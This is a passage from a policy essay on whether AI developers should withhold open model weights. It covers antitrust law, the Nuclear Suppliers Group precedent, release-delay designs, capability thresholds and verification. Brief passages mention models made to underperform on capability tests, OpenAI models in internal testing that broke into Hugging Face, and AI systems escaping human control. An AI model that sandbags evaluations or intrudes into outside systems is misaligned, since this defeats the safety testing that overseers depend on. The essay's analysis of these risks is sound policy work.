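Motive does affect how far to believe a company's warnings. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an official sees a 50 per cent chance that a new open model is dangerous. A laboratory with nothing to gain would warn about 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of safe ones, so its warning should raise the official's estimate to 90 per cent. A seller of closed models might warn about 95 per cent of dangerous models and 80 per cent of safe ones, so its warning should raise the estimate only to 54 per cent. Officials should discount a chip company's assurance that open models are safe in the same way, and rely more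 on testers such as UK AISI that sell neither models nor chips.

In its assessment of Anthropic's position, the law firm Mishcon de Reya finds the company's concerns about cyber attacks credible, but adds that restricting access may favour large AI companies and won't stop sophisticated attackers.

The effect on prices also depends on who takes part. A pledge by American developers alone would hardly affect prices, for the same reason that it would hardly change the lag. If Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral joined, the lag would lengthen, but sellers of closed models would also gain far more power over prices.

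### The dispute after Kimi K3

Within days of Kimi K3's launch in July 2026, reports appeared that American officials might restrict Chinese open models. On 24 July, 25 companies and other organisations responded with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that open weights create competition among suppliers of chips, cloud computing and applications as well as among model developers. They conceded that altered versions of a released model are hard to trace, but thought that defenders needed models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models would create "single points of failure".

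Most of the signatories had something to gain. Nvidia sells chips to everyone, and The State of AI points out that thousands of companies running their own models would buy more chips than five API providers would. According to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, Microsoft sells access to open models through its cloud service, as does Google, which signed later. Meta, Mistral and Reflection publish models themselves. Constantin (2026) reports in *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* that nearly 200 start-ups warned in a separate appeal that banning Chinese open models would put hundreds of them out of business and hand the market to Anthropic.

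OpenAI and Google joined the letter over the following weekend, although both still depend on selling closed models. That left Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reprints the letter with a longer list of more than 270 organisations that had signed by 3 August.

Microsoft and Amazon both signed a letter in favour of open models while profiting from closed ones, so a signature shows less about a company's interests than it might seem to. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that Microsoft owns about 27 per cent of OpenAI, and that a stake in Anthropic added 16.8 billion dollars to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026.

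OpenAI's signature is also hard to reconcile with a New York Times report. According to The Decoder's summary of it, *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed the administration to restrict their Chinese rivals, citing national security. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that the two companies, both planning to go public, would lock in their market position, and organised against them. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight" and thought it was mostly about money and market power. The newspaper's sources were current and former officials from government and industry, some of whom may have favoured one side. The newspaper is also suing OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright.

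OpenAI told the newspaper that both open and closed models have a role, and that Chinese progress was a reason for a national framework rather than an argument against openness. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had told journalists on 23 July that "having more models is a good thing", but had not said outright that he opposed a ban. The company could, without contradiction, favour open models in general and want action against particular developers it accuses of copying. The letter is compatible with that position, since it defends distillation as a normal technique but accepts legal remedies against unlawful copying.

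In a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei denied that the company had ever advocated a ban, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He conceded that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition. He added that it would do nothing about attackers, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for stricter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

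The concession deserves some weight because it goes against Anthropic's commercial interest. But the first two measures would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and a common test would be easier for closed models to pass, because only their developers can rely on filters that users can't remove. Masnick (2026) argues in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that Anthropic's requests would take away most of what makes open models useful.

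Testing costs also burden small companies more than large ones. A programme that costs 10 million dollars takes 0.1 per cent of revenue at a company that earns 10 billion, but 20 per cent at one that earns 50 million. Amodei would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities, which deals with much of this problem.

His position supports a release threshold based on danger, but not withholding harmless models for the sake of an access bargain, which in his view would mean giving up a public good.

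Chinese analysts made the monopoly charge against the United States as a whole. Ma Jihua told Global Times that the country wanted to keep "outsized profits from its technological monopoly" (Zhang, 2026, *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*). A government that already believed this would probably see a pledge by American companies to withhold their models as another attempt to protect that monopoly.

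### When rivals agree to withhold a product

The Supreme Court has protected companies that lobby together for curbs on a rival since 1961, even when they want to destroy the rival. An agreement among the companies to withhold models is much riskier under American antitrust law.

In July 2024, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US federal competition authorities, wrote that open-weight models could encourage innovation, reduce costs and give consumers more choice, though they didn't consider these benefits guaranteed. The year before, FTC staff had warned that companies might open their technology to attract users and close it later. Neither statement was binding, and the agency's leadership has since changed, but they suggest how a competition official might see a joint promise to publish less.

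Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat some kinds, including price-fixing and bare limits on output, as illegal per se and don't consider the companies' reasons. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, June 2026) examines how the law would treat a joint pause in AI development, and its reasoning can be applied to open weights.

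| How developers come to withhold weights | Likely position under American law |
|---|---|
| Each decides alone | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, whose tests decide what to withhold | Easier to defend, but the contracts may still work like an agreement between rivals |
| They promise one another | May be illegal per se as a limit on output |
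| A statute requires it | Antitrust problem largely disappears |

An agreement to withhold weights limits output less clearly than a pause would, because the companies would still sell hosted access. But a court might treat an agreement never to give a product away as a minimum price.

Arrangements that would make restraint more stable would also make it harder to defend. A minimum-participation condition ties each company's promise to the others', so it is written proof of an agreement between them. In the earlier example with four developers, B, C and D could pay A to keep its model off the market. Drug companies have made similar payments to delay cheap generic medicines, and in 2013 the Supreme Court held that such payments can violate antitrust law.

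Safety may not be a sufficient defence. In a case decided in 1978, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic when the danger is catastrophic and falls on people outside the market.

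David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, is more optimistic, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. He argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and count as ancillary restraints, which are limits that a legitimate joint project needs. This argument could help developers who withhold dangerous models. Developers who withheld harmless models would have to argue that scarcer access was itself the benefit, and a competition court would probably see it as the harm.

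In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition. It specifically mentions limits on production and technical development. An agreement may still be lawful if it meets four conditions:

1. It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
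3. It contains no restrictions beyond those needed to achieve the benefit.
4. It doesn't let the companies eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

The European Commission has reached opposite conclusions about two agreements relevant to AI. In 1999 it allowed manufacturers to agree to stop making the least energy-efficient washing machines, partly because of the environmental benefit. More recently it fined carmakers, about a billion dollars by Clubic's account, for agreeing not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required. An agreement to withhold dangerous models looks more like the washing machine agreement, but an agreement to withhold good, harmless ones looks more like the carmakers' because it would deny customers a better product. If every leading open developer joined, the agreement might also fail the fourth condition.

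### Laws, requests and waivers

A statute protects companies because obeying the law isn't a conspiracy, but a request from officials may not protect them. In 1940, oil companies accused of fixing prices argued that government officials had known of and approved their scheme, but the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. Developers who withheld models because the White House had asked them to could also be denied immunity. European law also excuses companies only if the government left them no real choice.

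Chinese developers might have a defence in American courts if Beijing ordered them to withhold models. In 2021 a federal appeals court threw out a price-fixing case against Chinese makers of vitamin C because Chinese law had required them to fix prices.

Legal protection wouldn't stop prices from rising. In the example, subscribers would still pay $600 million more a year if Congress had ordered the restraint, though Congress could at least attach conditions.

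Anthropic has asked for something narrower than a mandate. In an essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that frontier companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and limits to development, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. He wrote that the government would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded that, in his personal opinion, "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. Aidan Gomez of the Canadian developer Cohere objected to letting a few commercially aligned companies write the rules, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

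Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, saw no need for a waiver for the safety talks OpenAI was already holding with Anthropic and Google. But *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown.

Competition officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations have said that existing law already allows legitimate cooperation on safety. They can point to a 2014 policy under which companies may share technical information about cyber threats. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that this policy doesn't necessarily settle whether rivals may coordinate the timing of releases. The policy would therefore help two laboratories warn each other about an attack more than it would help them agree to withhold weights.

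Clearer guidance might not come soon. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and began consulting on new ones in February 2026. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still included a question for contributors about whether a coordinated slowdown needs special protection. Guidance also wouldn't bind private plaintiffs, who can claim three times their losses. One lawsuit already accuses leading AI developers of coordinating to slow progress, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

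### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

Governments that withheld nuclear technology faced much the same charge. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the test did not violate it. The main exporters realised that the treaty alone would not stop customers from turning civilian technology into a bomb.

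Nuclear suppliers also had a free-riding problem, since one that insisted on strict safeguards could lose the sale to one that didn't. In 1975, seven countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and France, began meeting in London to agree on common export conditions. The group thus included an important supplier, France, that had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and was not bound by it. Under the group's guidelines, published in 1978, buyers had to accept safeguards and promise not to make nuclear explosives. Suppliers were to be cautious about exporting plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium.

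Many developing countries called the group a cartel because the suppliers had met in secret, without their customers, and were withholding technology that Article IV of the treaty seemed to promise. The suppliers answered that the controls fulfilled their duty not to help other countries build weapons, and that nuclear trade would suffer if buyers could not be trusted. They published their rules, held seminars for outsiders in the 1990s, and admitted new members such as Argentina, Brazil and South Africa, eventually reaching 48 members.

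One good answer to the charge was that the members didn't fix prices and still competed to sell reactors. By contrast, uranium producers ran a cartel in the same decade, agreeing on minimum prices and dividing up sales.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group damaged its case in 2008, when it exempted India from the rule that buyers must accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. The United States had pushed for the exemption as part of a wider partnership with India. Countries that had accepted full safeguards could reasonably ask why India, which had refused them, now got similar access.

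The nuclear precedent supports restraint on dangerous AI models much better than restraint on harmless ones. The suppliers could explain why an enrichment plant needed special controls, but they would have found it far harder to justify withholding medical isotopes to make their reactor deals more attractive. They were also governments acting in their national interest, whereas companies that withheld models would be protecting their own sales.

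### Possible remedies

Having an independent body set the release threshold would remove the most obvious conflict of interest. AI Central points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when a competitor's model may go on sale. Treasury Secretary Bessent has proposed an independent regulator modelled on the body that oversees American stockbrokers, but companies would have a significant say in its safety reviews, according to The Straits Times. Their involvement could give the regulator technical knowledge it would otherwise lack, but it would do little to reassure a small open developer if its largest rivals supplied most of the expertise.

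An independent body could also keep the restraint as small as possible. In the earlier example, the best closed model scored 108 and the bargain needed a premium of 8 points, so developers had to withhold models scoring above 100. Sellers of closed models would make more money if the threshold were 90. A body with no stake in their sales could refuse to lower it, and everyone could then use free models scoring up to 100.

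Price guarantees deal with the harm to customers more directly. If the law capped the price in the subscription example at 5 dollars, subscribers would pay no more than before. But costs keep falling, so a fixed cap would soon be too high. The provider might also slow the service or allow fewer requests. A price cap also wouldn't give researchers the weights. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

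Someone would have to check that the provider kept its promises on price and quality. In September 2026 an American judge declined to break up Google's advertising technology business and ordered the company to change its conduct, under six years of supervision by a monitor and a technical committee. Similar supervision of an AI company is possible, but the monitor would have to keep up with several generations of models, and foreign customers would need a way to complain.

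An expiry date would keep the restraint temporary. If frontier models improve by 15 points a year, a model that is 6.4 months old is about 8 points behind. Developers could therefore publish each model after six and a half months and still maintain the premium the bargain needs. The bargain doesn't require permanent restraint on harmless models.

A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon in January may be just as dangerous in July, though, so the regulator should test it again before the restraint expires. Those who want to extend the restraint should have to show why. Even after it expires, a company that earns more from hosted access may keep its model closed, because expiry permits publication but doesn't require it.

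Equal limits on internal use would address a different advantage, a developer's ability to use a model in its own work while withholding it from others. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, puts the share of Anthropic's code written with its Claude Code tool at 80 per cent. Suppose a withheld model helps its developer improve by 18 points a year while competitors improve by 15. Restraint then helps the developer's lead grow by 3 points a year.

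The developer could reply that its own engineers are less likely than strangers to misuse the model. That is a fair point about criminals, but accidents can also happen inside the company. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were in internal testing. A rule could require a model to pass the same safety tests before wide use in the company's own research as before release of its weights, with exceptions for safety work. Outsiders can't easily see how a company uses its own models, so enforcement would need inspectors inside the company. Anthropic has already committed to admitting independent evaluators, a step that Holland & Knight notes requires no coordination with competitors.

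If rivals agreed on internal limits, they would restrict output even further and increase their legal risk, so a government would probably have to impose the limits. A company's response to the proposal would still reveal something about its motives, because a seller of closed models can support a ban on open ones while giving up very little, but would lose part of its lead by accepting the same limits on its own use.

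## Forms a commitment to restraint could take

Before promising not to release their strongest models openly, developers would have to agree on who makes the promise, which models it covers, when it expires, and what they may do if an outsider publishes an equally strong model first.

| Design | Who makes the promise | What it covers | When it ends | If an outsider publishes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
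| Permanent ban | All signatories | Any model above a threshold | Only if the parties amend it | Signatories still may not publish |
| Fixed delay | All signatories | Each new model above a threshold | A set time after launch | Signatories keep waiting, unless a clause lets them publish early |
| Matching rule | All signatories | Any model better than the best open one | When an open model catches up | Signatories may publish models as good as the outsider's |
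| Licensed transfer | The developer and the bodies that receive the weights | Weights sent under licence | When the licence runs out | The licence loses most of its value |
| Conditional promise | Named developers | Any model above a threshold | When a named developer publishes | Nothing changes, unless the agreement names the outsider |

Under any of these designs, the lag can last only until the quickest outsider openly releases a comparable model. The designs differ more in how much the signatories lose when that happens, how much they restrict competition, and how easy they are to enforce.

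| Design | Access premium | Free-riding | Market power | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | Grows every year if all close followers sign | Signatories lose users to outsiders for good | Greatest | Breaches are visible, but the threshold ages |
| Fixed delay | Lasts up to the length of the delay | Signatories lose users until the delay ends | Limited by the end date | Easiest, since anyone can check a date |
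| Matching rule | Follows the outsiders' lag | Signatories can respond at once | Depends on outsiders to compete | Needs an agreed test of quality |
| Licensed transfer | Survives unless the weights leak | Does nothing about outsiders | Lower if several bodies can offer the model | Hardest, with many copies to guard |
| Conditional promise | Lasts while every named developer complies | Deters only the named developers | As great as under a ban while it lasts | Needs a ruling on who broke the promise |

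### Permanent bans and the matching rule

The proposal closest to a permanent ban covers training instead of publication. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². The ban could last for decades, until developers can build superintelligent AI safely. Scher and colleagues suggest that security and access to AI infrastructure could persuade other countries to join, which would make this an access bargain too. But the coalition would have to offer computing power and the use of existing systems instead of a steady supply of much better models, because its members would have stopped training them.

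A permanent ban that covered only publication would let closed models keep improving. In the running example, frontier models gain 15 points a year. If every close follower signed, the best free model would stay at the threshold and the premium would grow by 15 points a year. The bargain would become more attractive to states over time but also very hard to leave, because a state that lost access after four years would fall back at least 60 points.

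Under a matching rule, developers promise only that they won't publish a model better than the best open one. This suits developers that fear losing users to an outsider, because they can publish an equally good model as soon as the outsider does. It also gives the outsider less reason to publish, since it won't be the only source of a strong free model for long.

If everybody signed, though, the rule would permanently ban publishing anything better than the best open model of the day. The parties could prevent this by also setting a maximum delay.

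They would also need to agree on what counts as better. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. Other open models did about as well, so a matching rule based on that test would have let OpenAI publish gpt-oss-120b and come close to letting it publish its best closed model.

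A signatory could also get around the rule by helping another company publish a model first, for instance by letting it train on the outputs of the signatory's models. The agreement would have to hold the signatory responsible for releases by any company it helps in this way.

### A 12-month delay with a rival at four months

OpenAI delayed the largest version of its GPT-2 model in 2019, publishing it 264 days after announcing it, by Commey's count. *Position* (2025) instead proposes a deadline, which would require laboratories to publish a small "analog" of each frontier model for outside researchers to study within one to three months of deploying the large one. An access bargain could include both a minimum wait for the large model and a deadline for the small one, because publishing the small model would probably reduce the premium on the large one only slightly.

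Suppose the provider and its partners promise to publish each new model 12 months after launch. As before, each point of advantage is worth one unit a year to the state, which discounts the future at 5 per cent a year. A rival outside the agreement publishes equally good models after four months.

| | No rival | Rival at four months |
|---|---|---|
| Lead over the best free model | 15 points | 5 points |
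| Value of access to every new model | 300 units | 100 units |
| Value of access to one model only | 7.5 units | 0.8 units |
| Value of access to every new model if progress slows to 6 points a year | 120 units | 40 units |

The rival's model removes two-thirds of the offer's value. A state would still give up something worth 50 units for the offer, but not something worth 150. The provider also gains nothing by waiting the last eight months, because the state can already use the rival's model. Programmers meanwhile get used to that model and may stay with it.

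An early-release clause would let the provider respond in the fourth month by publishing a model that had passed the safety tests and was no stronger than the rival's. This would combine the delay with the matching rule. The state would lose nothing, because the premium on that model would already be gone.

An access bargain can work even if each model's lead over open models is temporary, provided that the state gets each new model at launch. A single model would lose its whole lead within a year, and no state should accept permanent limits in exchange for such a brief advantage. The agreement would therefore have to guarantee access to later models.

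The bargain also depends on frontier models continuing to improve. If its limits slowed the providers' progress to 6 points a year, the offer would be worth only 40 units with the rival, too little for a concession worth 50. An agreement meant to slow AI development would thus undermine an access offer based on a fixed delay. The parties could instead define the delay by a gap in capability. An 8-point gap would take about six and a half months to open at 15 points a year and 16 months at 6. Signatories would then hold models back for longer when progress was slower, although the rival could still publish after four months.

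### Using the delay to prepare defences

A delay can be useful even if it gives negotiators nothing to trade. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argues that governments should use the time before a dangerous capability spreads to prepare for it. She was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, to keep such capabilities from malicious users by tracking chips, guarding weights and building safeguards into models.

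Toner accepts that advanced AI could help people attack power grids or make biological weapons, but she objects that nobody can keep a fixed capability scarce for long, because matching an existing model soon becomes much cheaper than building it was. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. To keep the capability scarce, governments would have to watch more and more people using smaller and smaller machines, which she thinks would threaten freedom and still fail.

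She compares this to a world where a nuclear weapon needed less uranium each year, until even the traces in ordinary soil mattered. By contrast, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* describes real nuclear controls as enormously costly but at least somewhat enforceable, because the weapons depend on enriched uranium.

Toner calls the time between when a capability first appears and when it becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". Governments could use it to train the operators of critical infrastructure, build new defences into common software, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. She offers these as illustrations, since she isn't an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. Governments could lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases somewhat, or by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier.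 Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, had already urged governments to reduce the harm from capabilities that spread, because controlling their spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

Preparation may not be enough. Barnett and Scher (*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, 2025) are pessimistic about relying on defence because some technologies, such as biological weapons, look much easier to use for attack than to defend against. Toner concedes that the buffer could be too short if AI advances very fast. She also limits her argument to misuse and is much less confident that societies could adapt to AI systems that escaped human control.

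Her argument is less of a problem for an access bargain than for a permanent ban on dangerous models. Developers can maintain the access premium by holding back each new model, even though every old one eventually spreads. States that joined could use hosted access during the delay to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

The rival in the example would also shorten this period. At Commey's illustrative rates, the chance that selected defenders deploy protection in time would fall from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent.

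Commey recommends making public release depend on results, such as tested patches, rather than on a fixed date, so that defenders don't run out of time. But this would also give a company that sells hosted access a reason to drag out the preparations. A bargain could let an independent body decide whether to grant extensions for unfinished defences.

### Sending weights to licensed bodies

Licensed transfer could let several bodies in a member state offer the model to local customers and compete on price, which neither a ban nor a delay allows.

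*Beyond the binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) in Brussels, suggests that developers let only credentialed researchers download models above a safety threshold, as UK Biobank does with medical data. Others could experiment with the models in a "sandbox", a closed environment where they couldn't copy the weights. CFG warns against relying on the licence alone. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open models, but people allegedly used them for military purposes anyway.

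The licensed bodies would also have to guard the weights well. In 2024 Belfield wrote that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, at which a developer can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Security may have improved since, but a university or health ministry would struggle to meet a standard that the leading laboratories had missed.

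Providers could reduce the damage from leaks by sending only older models. If a rival's open models were four months behind, a leak of a five-month-old model would not reduce the premium. But the ministry could already download the rival's model, so it would have little reason to accept the licence. Newer models are more useful to the recipient, but leaking them would also do more harm to the bargain.

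### Choosing the threshold

China's draft controls use training compute, size and rank to identify the models they cover, and developers could also use capability test results. All four measures have loopholes and become outdated.

| Measure | How a developer could get round it | How it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Train on a stronger model's answers, or leave later stages of training out of the count | Better methods achieve the same results with less computing |
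| Parameter count | Stop just below the limit | Small models come to match older large ones |
| Rank | Pick a favourable ranking, or publish before anyone has ranked the model | It follows the frontier, but ignores how dangerous the models are |
| Tested capability | Make the model do badly on the test | Models reach the top of the scale, or develop dangerous abilities that the test doesn't cover |

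The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ training operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Some existing models already exceeded the 10²⁴ limit that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10²⁴. Under one proposal in the review, governments would reconsider the threshold at least once a year. Another source recommends doing so as often as every couple of months.

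A single compute threshold can't both catch dangerous models and protect the access premium for long, because the two purposes require it to move in opposite directions. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations to achieve today and the amount halves each year. In three years, 1.25 × 10²⁵ would be enough, so the threshold would have to fall to keep catching models with that capability. Protecting the access premium requires a threshold that rises with the frontier. Belfield expects the threshold for government scrutiny to rise too, so that it affects only a few frontier systems.

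Belfield explains that governments base rules on compute because a model's capabilities often become clear only after training. This is a good reason to use compute in rules about training, but a weaker reason to use it in rules about publication, because the developer can test the finished model before publishing it.

The tests can't certify that a model is safe, as UK AISI has acknowledged. Scholefield and colleagues describe Righetti's argument that low scores are better evidence than high ones. A model that can't answer hard questions about pathogens probably can't help anyone make a biological weapon, but one that can answer them may not be able to help a novice. An agreement could therefore use compute to select models for testing, clear those that score badly, and examine the rest more closely. Before clearing a model, testers would have to make sure that it was performing as well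 as it could.

Defining the restricted models by rank, or by their gap in points from the leading model, would suit the bargain better than a fixed threshold, since both measures move with the frontier. But a rule covering the top ten would always restrict ten models, even if the tenth were so far behind that publishing it would hardly affect the premium. A gap in points avoids this problem, though the parties would need an index they all trusted.

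### Telling a breach from a theft

Anyone can see when a developer has published its weights. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper wrote in The Wire China in June 2026 that open models are a practical place for the United States and China to start cooperating, because researchers anywhere can inspect them without special equipment or trust between the governments. They propose a joint technical group that could lead to shared standards and perhaps limits on capability.

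The limits that states accept in return may be much harder to check. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine how little computing a violation can require before enforcement stops working. They expect that inspectors will still be able to monitor known chips and track new ones, but not find small hidden facilities. Satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

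Even when a model's weights are public, it may not be clear who is responsible. Investigators could trace a stolen model to its developer by comparing it with the developer's copy, but the comparison would not show who took it. With licensed transfer, the provider could put a different hidden mark in each recipient's copy, though CFG notes that people can still evade current tracing techniques. A distilled model has new weights, so investigators would have to rely on the provider's records of requests.

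A developer that wanted to break its promise could guard its weights badly and then report a theft. If the agreement punished only deliberate publication, the other parties would find the developer's account hard to disprove. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that whistleblower programmes can help to verify many kinds of rule. In this case, an employee might be the only witness.

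If the agreement held developers responsible for every copy of their models that got out, they would guard their weights more carefully, but a hostile government could wreck the bargain by stealing a single model. The parties could avoid this while still encouraging good security by setting a security standard, inspecting the developers in advance, and penalising a developer after a theft only if it had failed to meet the standard.

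A conditional promise would be the most vulnerable to mistakes, because one apparent breach frees every developer to publish. Suppose five developers have signed, and each has a 4 per cent chance a year of a theft that the others mistake for a deliberate release. The agreement then has about an 18 per cent chance of collapsing in any year. If the developers published every frontier model from then on, an offer otherwise worth 100 units would be worth about 20.

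If a model leaked, the agreement could require a 60-day investigation before other developers published theirs. If the investigators found a breach, or couldn't determine whether there was one, the other developers could publish models no stronger than the leaked one. The premium would shrink for a while, but developers would still have to hold back the next generation of models.
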